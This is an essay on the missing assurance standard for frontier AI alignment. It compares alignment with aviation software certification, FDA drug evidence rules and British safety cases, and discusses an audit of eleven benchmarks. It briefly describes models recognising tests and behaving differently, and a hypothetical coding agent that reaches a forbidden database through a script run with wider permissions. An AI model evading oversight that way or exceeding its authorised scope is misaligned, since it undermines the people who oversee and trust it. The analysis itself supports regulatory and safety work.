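# The missing standard for AI alignment and what it means for regulators

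## What it means to verify, validate or evaluate an AI system's alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Alignment matters most in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because developers now connect them to tools and let them work for long stretches with little human review. Anyone who buys, insures or regulates such a system has reason to ask how the developer knows it is aligned.

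Regulators of aircraft or medical devices ask manufacturers similar questions and expect assurance in reply, meaning evidence and argument that give other people justified confidence in a claim about a system. Mature industries have assurance standards, which are agreed documents setting out what evidence a manufacturer needs before anyone may accept the claim. A standard contains acceptance criteria, the tests that evidence must meet to be sufficient. For example, the criteria in a standard for ladders might require a ladder to hold a certain load for a certain time and bend no further than a certain distance. Nobody has yet agreed on a comparable standard for the alignment of a frontier model.

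A conformity assessment is a formal check that a product or organization meets a standard or a law. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the vocabulary for this work. Its definitions are based on the "specified requirement", which is any stated need or expectation. The assessor can be the product's maker, a party with an interest in using the product (ISO/IEC include consumer-protection regulators here), or an independent body. A consultant who works under the maker's control counts as the maker.

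ISO/IEC allow requirements to be general or detailed, and an inspector may use professional judgment to decide whether a product meets a general one. Before an audit, someone has to define the requirements so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Conformity assessment therefore needs stated requirements, but they don't have to include a numerical pass mark.

### Building the product right and building the right product

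Engineers check a system through verification and validation. The best-known statement of the difference comes from Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). In the wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* attributes to him, verification means asking "am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "am I building the right product?"

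Verification checks a system against its stated specification. *System Verification*, an article by Snoderly and Faisandier in an online reference work for systems engineers, breaks the process into steps. The engineer picks the element to check and the reference that defines the expected result, runs the check, compares the actual result with the expected one, and determines how correct the element is. The comparison generally gives a yes or a no.

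Validation checks that the specification and the system serve the real need in the conditions of use. A system can pass verification and fail validation if its specification described the wrong thing. *System Validation*, by Faisandier and Adcock, describes nearly the same steps but adds a final one, in which somebody must decide whether the degree of compliance is acceptable, which may require a value judgment.

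The main engineering standards distinguish verification from validation. IEEE (2024) covers both in its standard 1012 and varies the required work with the system's integrity level, a grade for how much depends on the system working. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023), the life-cycle standard numbered 15288, lists them as separate processes, with a "transition" process between them in which the system moves into its operating environment. Conformity assessors use the two words a little differently. For ISO/IEC, verification can confirm that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation can confirm that a claim about future use is plausible. On this usage, a developer's promise about what an AI system will do next year can be confirmed only as plausible.

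Evaluation is narrower than verification or validation because it only measures how a system behaves on chosen tests. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, AI researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyze the responses, sometimes to learn what the system can do and sometimes to look for problematic behavior. The results have no pass mark unless someone sets one. Snoderly and Faisandier list testing as one of six verification techniques, along with inspection, analysis, comparison with similar systems, demonstration and sampling, and they include relying on testing alone among the common mistakes.

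### A coding agent that works alone

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to finish programming tasks without help. A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it edit files, run programs and access a network. The developer claims that the agent stays within its authorized scope when unsupervised.

To verify the claim, an engineer needs a reference to compare the agent with, and the claim's wording does not provide one. A specification would have to list the repositories, accounts and network addresses that the agent may use, and say what it should do with a password it finds by accident. No such list covers every case. For example, the agent might never open a forbidden database itself, but write a script that opens it when another program runs the script with wider permissions. The task may also prove impossible within the boundary, so the specification would have to state whether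 the agent should then stop or ask for more access. It would also have to define "unsupervised", since a person might approve every command, read the logs the next morning or never look at all. Finally, it would have to state how many violations in how many runs are compatible with "stays within".

Faisandier and Adcock cite the systems engineer Dennis Buede's rule that a requirement is verifiable if someone has defined a finite and cost-effective process for checking it. The requirement "The agent writes no file outside the project folder" is verifiable because an engineer can log every write. No one has a finite process for checking "The agent does nothing that its user would object to", which is much closer to what people mean by alignment.

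Even if the specification existed and the agent passed every check in it, validation would still have to establish that the boundary in the specification is where the company needs it. It would also have to establish that the agent respects that boundary in the company's own systems, with live credentials, outdated documentation and colleagues who give conflicting instructions. The company might discover, for example, that the project folder holds customer records nobody had thought to exclude, which would make the specification inadequate even though the agent met it.

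A test score alone supports a much weaker claim. Suppose the agent kept to its scope in all 1,000 scripted tasks of an evaluation. If the tasks are independent and resemble the real work, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below about 3 in 1,000 (the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05). An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could stay under that bound and still leave its scope nearly 30 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm each violation does and who bears it, which is a matter for an acceptance criterion. The score also doesn't support a claim about how the agent behaves "when unsupervised", because somebody was recording every run.

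### Why alignment strains all three

Any complicated software raises some of these problems. According to *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter that works from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, engineers put as much as they can of what software is intended to do into a specification, but part of it stays informal. That part may be small for a braking controller, but it makes up most of alignment, because the intentions of developers and users extend to situations that neither has imagined, and the two groups may want different things.

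Validation is difficult for a general-purpose model because it presupposes a specific intended use, and such a model has no single one. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the difficulty as a formula, *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*). *B* is the deployed system's behavior, and *M* is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *S* is the scaffolding around the model, such as its prompt, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. A tester who examines *M* alone cannot work out *B* unless *S* and *C* stay constant or make no difference.

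They illustrate the point with two clinical systems built on one model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. Because the weights are identical, a test of the weights could not tell the two systems apart. Giving a coding agent a new tool or wider network permission likewise changes the system without changing the weights. Engineers knew this about other systems long before AI. Faisandier and Adcock warn that a compliant result can become non-compliant when the environment changes, and that no result is definitive until the complete system runs in its real environment. A regulator who has to decide before release therefore does not yet have a definitive result.

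One problem with evaluation is that a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. But Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

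### An audit of eleven benchmarks

Published tests could still cover much of what is needed to support an alignment claim. To examine this, Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, audited eleven benchmarks in May 2026. Benchmarks are shared sets of tasks with a scoring method that lets developers compare models. Five of the eleven score the quality of a model's responses, four test how a model handles an interaction, and one, WildBench, takes its tasks from more than a million logged conversations with real users. The last, JudgeBench, tests the AI judges that some benchmarks use for scoring, and served as a control.

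Two trained coders from outside the author team graded each benchmark on eight dimensions by reading its paper and official documentation, without running any models. A grade of 0 meant that the benchmark left the dimension out, 1 that it covered the dimension partly or incidentally, and 2 that it explicitly measured it. The coders had to record evidence from the source for every grade above 0. They agreed on 81 of the 88 grades, a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the other seven through discussion, with a senior adjudicator for two of them.

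| Benchmark | Total (of 16) | Dimensions with the top grade of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 | none |
| IFEval | 0 | none |
| JudgeBench (control) | 0 | none |
| Arena-Hard | 1 | none |
| WildBench | 2 | none |
| Chatbot Arena | 4 | none |
| MT-Bench | 4 | keeping track of context over several turns |
| Rifts | 6 | clarifying unclear requests; shared understanding |
| CURATe | 7 | context over several turns; adapting to the individual user |
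| τ-bench | 8 | context over several turns; realistic workflow and oversight |
| Common Ground | 8 | context over several turns; shared understanding; who does the work of repairing misunderstandings |

The main finding concerns the two dimensions missing from the right-hand column. All eleven benchmarks received a 0 for "verification support". In the paper, this term means features that help a user check an answer, such as stated uncertainty or citations, a narrower meaning than verification has in engineering. "Process steerability", the user's control over how the model reaches its answer, received a single 1, for τ-bench. The coders later graded five more benchmarks, including HELM and MMLU-Pro, and gave all five a 0 on both dimensions.

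For the coding agent, the most informative dimension is workflow and oversight. A benchmark scored 2 on this dimension only if policy limits, review or boundaries of authority affected what counted as success. Only τ-bench, which simulates agents using tools under a set of rules, received that score. None of the eight dimensions covers whether a system acts the same when it believes it is unobserved, so the audit provides no evidence about that half of the developer's claim.

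The rubric comes largely from research on how people interact with computers, and the authors accept that a rubric based on other research, such as work on reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it), would yield a different audit. They also chose the benchmarks for their relevance to interaction rather than sampling them. The audit covers public benchmarks, while AI companies run many evaluations in-house. Its zeros are good evidence about what these benchmarks score but weak evidence about everything that developers test.

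Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested scaffolding by having three models each answer 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Coders graded the 180 transcripts without knowing which prompt had been used. On the questions that left out needed information, a prompt that called for stated confidence, assumptions and ways to check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average grade for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four prompts, and Llama 4 Scout's highest average, 1.25, came with the plain prompt. Each average rests on only 12 transcripts, and it is unsurprising that a model can follow an instruction to help users check its answers. The more informative result is that the instruction worked on one model and had no measurable effect on another, so a developer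 cannot validate a scaffold on one model and assume the result holds for the next.

As a remedy, the paper proposes that anyone who claims an AI system is aligned publish a six-row profile of the evidence, including the scaffolding, the context and the scope of the claim. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. The paper describes the profile as a vocabulary and expressly not a certification checklist, so a regulator who received a profile would learn which evidence exists but would still have to decide whether it is enough.

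### Three senses of "unverified"

A model is unverified if it lacks the required evidence. It can lack that evidence in three ways, which call for different responses.

Evidence may be missing because nobody assessed the model. If the coding agent's developer ships it without a single test of scope, someone could still gather the evidence, and a regulator can order the tests. Often the assessment is only partial. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had narrowed its pre-release assessment of OpenAI's Astra model and had received four business days for the work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

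A model may also have been assessed and fallen short. Suppose a rule requires 3,000 test runs without a write outside the project folder. If the agent makes four such writes, the regulator has evidence of a fault in the agent and can refuse approval until the developer repairs it. If the developer completed only 1,000 runs and saw no violation, the evidence is insufficient, but the agent may be sound. With such a rule, both shortfalls are visible, and the developer knows whether to repair the agent or complete the remaining runs.

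The remaining possibility is that nobody can finish the assessment because there is no criterion. The developer can show 1,000 clean runs, a log of every command and a favorable report from an outside evaluator, but there is no agreed test for judging this evidence. Frontier AI companies are close to this position on alignment. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document committing their companies to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR found that outside evaluators work without a uniform set of rules. Ordering more tests is the obvious remedy when nobody has assessed a model, but here it would produce more results without helping the regulator decide whether they are sufficient.

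## The argument that missing evidence cannot be seen without a standard

There is an argument that a regulator in this position cannot even find the model unverified. It has four steps.

1. To find a product unverified is to find that required evidence is missing.
2. Only an acceptance criterion fixes which evidence is required.
3. No agreed criterion exists for the alignment of a frontier model.
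4. A regulator can therefore suspect that a model is unverified but cannot make the finding.

People can act on a finding in ways they cannot act on a suspicion. The regulator can record a finding, the developer can repair the fault or contest it, and a court can check it. An official may suspect that the tasks in the coding agent's 1,000 clean runs were too easy, but without a standard, the official cannot point to a rule that required harder ones. The argument applies mainly to developers who have tested a great deal, as the large AI companies have, because anyone can see that evidence is missing when a developer has tested nothing.

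Turning the argument into advice for governments takes two more steps.

5. Regulators need that finding before they can hold a model back.
6. Somebody should therefore write the standard first.

Four rival views each deny a different step. None of them needs to deny that the criterion is missing.

| Rival view | Step it denies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can judge a safety argument without fixed criteria | 2 | Experts can decide case by case whether the evidence is sufficient |
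| A system counts as unverified until its developer proves otherwise | 1 | "Unverified" is every system's starting status, so the regulator has nothing to find |
| Law should test conduct and capability instead of alignment | 5 | Regulators can act on what a model can do or on what a company did |
| Standards written now would fix weak tests in place | 6 | A premature standard would make weak evidence look sufficient |

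### What an aviation inspector can point to

The argument draws its support from industries where inspectors routinely identify missing evidence. Makers of aircraft software work to DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. A developer has 71 objectives to meet at Level A, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. Developers have some freedom in how they work, but according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), they need stringent evidence for every objective they claim to have met.

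Several objectives concern traceability. The developer must be able to trace each system requirement to the software requirements, source code and test cases, and trace the code back to the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which applies the idea to AI governance, says the underlying principle makes both gaps and extraneous content identifiable. A requirement with no test is a gap. The developer must justify or remove extraneous code, meaning code that serves no requirement.

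Other objectives concern structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning should sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. The developer needs three tests:

- low with the gear up, when the warning should sound
- low with the gear down, when it should stay silent
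- high with the gear up, when it should also stay silent

If the developer ran only the first two tests, a program that ignored altitude would have passed. An inspector can name the file, line, condition and missing test without judging whether the aircraft is safe.

For whole aircraft systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a target in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B that a catastrophic failure should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Engineers calculate this probability because a billion flight hours, about 114,000 years, is too long to test. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. If both channels share a power supply, the multiplication is invalid, and an inspector can point out that the analysis of this shared cause is missing.

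Engineers have no comparable failure rate for a program, so regulators accept work done under DO-178C instead of a number. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls the 10⁻⁹ figure a target for the assurance argument rather than a measured achievement. Aviation's approach is relevant to what an alignment standard would need because regulators and manufacturers agreed on the work they would accept as evidence without waiting for a way to measure software safety. An inspector can therefore see when a piece of that work is missing.

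### A drug trial with no comparison group

American law sets the criterion for evidence that a drug works. Until 1962, a manufacturer had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it was effective. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year required substantial evidence of effectiveness, which they defined in terms of "adequate and well-controlled investigations". A regulation, 21 CFR 314.126, lists the features of such investigations, including a valid comparison with a control, a way of assigning patients that reduces bias, and well-defined methods of measuring how patients respond. It does not allow uncontrolled studies to be the sole basis for approving a claim of effectiveness.

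Suppose a manufacturer gives a migraine drug to 400 patients and 300 of them feel better within a day. Many migraines pass within a day anyway, and the manufacturer has no comparison group, either in the same trial or from past records. A reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can say in one sentence what evidence is missing, even though the drug may work. The agency can also refuse to file an application that plainly lacks required content, in which case the full review never begins.

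The history fits the argument imperfectly. The FDA did not define the features of an adequate study in a regulation until 1970. By then, expert panels under the National Academy of Sciences had already judged several thousand older drug products against the general wording of the 1962 law and found the evidence for many of them inadequate. The detailed rule mattered most when manufacturers contested the FDA's decisions. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed the FDA to deny a manufacturer a hearing if its studies conclusively failed the regulation's precise terms, but noted that other terms called for judgment. So experts could reach findings under a general criterion, but the agency needed a precise one to enforce them quickly. This counts against step 2 if "criterion" means a detailed list, but not if it can mean a general written requirement, because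 Congress had already written into the law that controlled studies were necessary.

### Machine learning under an old aviation standard

Aviation also shows what happens when a new technology falls under a standard written for an older one. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect what software does to documented requirements and test each requirement. They can do this with conventional software because programmers wrote the logic, but a machine learning model trained on large collections of data picks up statistical relationships that no programmer wrote down.

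The developer of a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image can trace the requirement "detect the runway in fog" to training images and tests. The developer can't trace it to any particular part of the network, because the ability is spread over a great many numerical weights. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write standards for aviation equipment, make the same point in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. They say that the machine develops the low-level design, and that engineers can neither understand this design directly nor trace it directly to functional needs.

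Structural coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. The program that runs such a network is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions, with few of the "if" statements that coverage tests are meant to explore, so one photograph of a runway can exercise nearly every line. The developer could then report almost complete coverage, although the network might fail on the next image, because coverage measures which lines ran and doesn't test whether the weights are right.

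An inspector who applies DO-178C to the network can therefore identify which objectives the developer has no meaningful way to meet, and so which evidence is missing. The joint committee of the two standards bodies did this for the whole field in 2021. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, published by SAE International, analyzed how and why engineers could not reliably use existing standards for AI, and listed the concerns a future standard would have to address.

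This supports the argument, with a qualification. No standard for machine learning existed in 2021, but aviation engineers could still say what evidence was missing because DO-178C applies to whatever software performs a given job in the aircraft. A neural network that takes over a job with catastrophic failure modes is subject to the requirements for that job. A frontier model has no single job, so it has no such set of requirements. The comparison would be closer if regulators assessed a model for one use at a time, such as triaging patients or controlling a substation, because some of those uses already have standards.

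Replacing the failed objectives has been slow. The joint committee began work in 2019 on ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, describes the planned process as W-shaped. The first V covers the design and validation of the model, and the second covers its implementation and verification on the hardware that will fly. The committee intends to reuse as much of DO-178C as it can. The paper predicts that regulators will recognize the result as a means of compliance, so a manufacturer who follows it will have met the rules.

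The first issue of the standard will be narrow. The draft that the committee presented in August 2025 covers only supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labeled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it for anything above Level C, so a network whose failure could be catastrophic cannot be approved under it. Even so, the first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft with a target of December 31. By mid-2027, the group plans to finish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers of frontier models use reinforcement learning heavily, so the first issue would not cover their models.

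The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules that the standard would help manufacturers meet. It published its first proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

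EASA ranks AI by how much it does without a person. At Level 2, a system can take decisions and actions automatically while a human oversees it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time, which is how the coding agent would work. The first proposal doesn't cover Level 3, which appears only in a concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026. That paper also adds reinforcement learning. So even regulators with a detailed standard to build on and seven years of committee work have no finished criterion for the systems that most resemble AI agents.

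### What an outside reader of a risk rating could call missing

In 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and higher, at "low", for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. An outside reader can notice the change, read the company's reasons, and judge whether they are convincing.

The aviation inspector can say that a Level A program lacks the test with the aircraft high and the gear up, but that reader would find it much harder to identify a missing test for Opus 5.5. Doing so would require an agreed list of the tests needed for a "low" rating, and there isn't one. There is also no agreed criterion for whether a model rated "low" is fit for release, so the reader cannot tell whether the change between the two models crossed an important threshold. The only list available is what Anthropic has promised to do. A reader can hold the company to those promises, but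 the company can change them.

Developers usually describe their evaluations in a "system card" released with the model, but NPR found that it can contain few details of how they got the results. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what goes into such reports or what evaluators may leave out. If a test is missing from a report, a reader cannot tell whether the company decided to skip it, ran it without reporting it, or never thought of it.

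One might try to write the list by copying DO-178C's traceability, linking every claim about a model to its evidence. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* proposes a version of this for governance documents but cautions that the method transfers only partially. Traceability works for aircraft software because requirements and code share a formal basis, so a tester can check one against the other objectively. Policies in ordinary language have no such basis. The links would help a reader find claims with no evidence attached, but the reader would still have to judge whether the evidence for the other claims was any good.

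### Who accepts the premises

Step 3, which states that no agreed criterion exists, has wide support among people who study or carry out AI assessments. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four proposals for regulating AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. All four face the difficulty of choosing standards to put the values of trustworthy AI into practice, given what the article calls "the lack of technical consensus". The article counts a proposal as technically feasible only if the engineering solutions it depends on exist and have consensus support. It gives fairness as an example of a goal with several technical interpretations, some of which conflict. Alignment has the same problem, since a developer and a user may intend different things.

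Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) applies this argument to licensing. A licensing agency would need clear eligibility criteria or standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, and these would take months, if not years, to establish. The brief also warns that, without clear guidance, policymakers should not expect different bodies to apply a term such as "dangerous capabilities" uniformly.

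Guha and his co-authors accept that the criterion is missing but still want officials to collect evidence. They recommend that companies report harmful incidents and that outside auditors work under government oversight, so that the government can learn about risks and verify companies' claims. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the advice to write the standard first.

Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, argues that the criterion is hard to write because alignment research, unlike most AI research, has to show that a system will not do certain things, even when somebody tries to make it do them or conditions change. The possible inputs to a capable general-purpose model are effectively unbounded, he argues, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it fails. He also rejects borrowing aviation's number, because alignment lacks the records of past failures, the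 well-defined failure modes and the stable behavior over time that would give a figure such as 10⁻⁹ a clear meaning. He would instead borrow the principle that the evidence for a safety claim should become more stringent as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

Two officials could apply that principle and agree that a model with access to a power grid needs more evidence than a chatbot for recipes, yet still disagree about whether the developer's file contains enough. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for research on AI safety, such as releasing data and commissioning an independent team to try to break a result. He doesn't claim to settle how much evidence is enough, and he describes the code's aim as making claims auditable rather than certifying that any system is safe.

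Evaluators describe the same gap from experience. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the test settings. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American) that auditors are taking on independent checks of frontier AI companies with no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

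Auditors do not yet agree on what they need to see. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Anthropic's plan to place evaluators inside the company would provide that access. But Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, said the arrangement was likely to lead to "cultural capture", in which auditors come to share the outlook of the staff they work beside. Aviation inspectors don't have to settle such questions again at each manufacturer.

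None of these people, however, defends step 4, which denies that a regulator can make the finding, and Mallen's position is in some tension with it. He told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal, a judgment he reached without an agreed criterion. If an expert can judge evidence strong without one, a regulator's expert can presumably judge it weak, although the developer could hire another expert who disagreed.

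### Knowing one requirement without knowing them all

Step 4 also does not follow from step 3. An agreed standard would specify which evidence is sufficient. But a regulator can find a model unverified by identifying one necessary piece of evidence that is missing, and it's possible to know that something is necessary without knowing what would be sufficient. For example, a person can tell that 91,374 is not prime, because it is even, without knowing how to prove that a number is prime.

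The objection, applied to alignment, is that an official can reject some files today, before anyone knows which standard will be adopted. If every standard that competent people might eventually adopt would require a certain item, a file without that item would fail all of them.

Step 2 is false as it stands, because the wording of a developer's claim determines some of the evidence needed to support it. The coding agent's developer claims that the agent stays within its scope when unsupervised. If the logs show that the agent was told at the start of every test that a reviewer was watching, the file contains no evidence about unsupervised work. An official can name that gap as precisely as an aviation inspector names a missing test.

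Other items come from partial standards. AEF-1 doesn't test whether a model is safe, but it let outsiders see that SecureBio had too little time with Astra. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five features of good evidence and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He graded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite any of these could be as high as 28%. Still, he could say what each paper lacked without knowing how to prove a model aligned.

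One reply in defense of the argument is that people would still have to agree on what is "necessary", and the experts disagree. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors have to find a way to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced by having people review random samples of a model's interactions, because this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. But the two positions are compatible, since sampling could be necessary even if, as Steinhardt argues, it would not be enough. People may find it easier to agree on a few items that any adequate file must contain than on a complete list.

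The second reply, which is more damaging, is that once a developer supplies the necessary items, the official can't name anything else that is missing. Suppose the coding agent's developer repeats the tests without mentioning a reviewer, brings in an outside evaluator and gives that evaluator as long as AEF-1 suggests. The official may still suspect that the tasks were too easy, but again has no standard to judge them by. Necessary conditions give a regulator grounds to refuse some models but not to approve any. If a file meets every condition anyone can name and nobody can say whether that is enough, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

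## The view that regulators can judge a safety argument without fixed criteria

Some regulators regularly make decisions without a complete list of the evidence they need. British inspectors of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms work under goal-based regulation, in which the rules state what outcome the operator must demonstrate and let the operator choose how to demonstrate it. People who favor this approach for AI deny step 2 of the argument, that only an acceptance criterion determines which evidence is required. They think competent people can read a developer's argument about a particular system and judge whether the evidence supports it.

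### How goal-based regulation works

The process starts with a goal written into law. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act (1974) requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". More specific rules require the operator of a dangerous installation to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Inspectors challenge the case, ask for more work where they find it weak, and decide whether to accept it. The operator then has to run the installation as the case describes and revise the case when something important changes.

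A safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose the coding agent's developer claims that the agent cannot alter a customer's live database. The evidence is a record showing that the agent's account has no permission to write to the database, plus an outside team's 500 failed attempts to get around this. The argument is that the agent can reach the database only through that account. An inspector might point out that the agent also writes scripts, which a server with wider permissions runs every night. All the evidence is accurate, but the argument is wrong. This mistake would have been much harder to find if the developer had submitted only the test results.

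Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

In Britain, "safe enough" usually means that the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an unsupported underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can decline a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

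For example, suppose that an explosion would kill 20 people and has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, and that a new valve would reduce that probability to 1 in 100,000. Over the plant's remaining 25 years, the valve would prevent an average of 20 × 25 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.045 deaths. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £90,000. The operator could not refuse a valve that cost £100,000, because that is only slightly more than the benefit, but could probably refuse one that cost £5 million. No statute sets the point between those figures at which the disproportion becomes gross.

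Operators don't do this calculation for every component. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects them to start from "relevant good practice", meaning the codes and standards it already recognizes as satisfying the law.

Nuclear inspectors also use the Safety Assessment Principles, published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The principles guide inspectors' judgment and are not law, but some contain numbers. They set two figures for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a member of the public nearby. The "basic safety level" is 1 in 10,000, which ONR expects any new plant at least to meet. The "basic safety objective" is 1 in a million, below which inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements. The operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), whichever figure it meets.

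### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

Britain extended safety cases to offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster. On July 6, 1988, workers on this North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its pressure safety valve. Condensate, a light liquid fuel, escaped and exploded. The fire ruptured pipelines carrying gas from neighboring platforms, and 167 people died, many while waiting in the accommodation block to be evacuated.

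Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that the platform's permit system for maintenance work had broken down, and that a government inspector had visited in June 1988 without noticing. The rules at the time dealt mostly with particular equipment, and none required the operator, Occidental, to show how it would prevent a major fire or how its workers would survive one. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case and that HSE take over regulating offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production.

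The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put these recommendations into law. An operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks, and show that it had made them ALARP. From late 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

The evidence that this reduced harm is weak. No installation in British waters has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but such accidents were already rare. British offshore fields had been producing for 21 years when Piper Alpha exploded. If disasters of that size had continued at an average of one every 21 years, the chance of none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would be *e*^(−33/21), or about 21%. Other things also changed at about the same time. The government ordered operators to fit emergency valves on pipelines in 1989,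 HSE took over in 1991, and companies replaced old equipment. Oil and gas leaks are common enough to give better statistics, but HSE's database of them starts in 1992, so there is no equally complete record from before the regime for comparison.

HSE also found that installations with accepted safety cases could be poorly maintained. Between 2004 and 2007, its inspectors visited about 100 installations and found widespread problems in the upkeep of equipment that the safety cases relied on.

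### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a very hot air duct, a danger present in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier to identify dangers of this kind.

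Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the case, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed that saw the safety case as mere paperwork.

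Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence for that conclusion and explain away evidence against it. Leveson would instead ask engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm. She also complained that writers on safety cases mostly offered opinions and advice on preparing them, with little data on whether they work.

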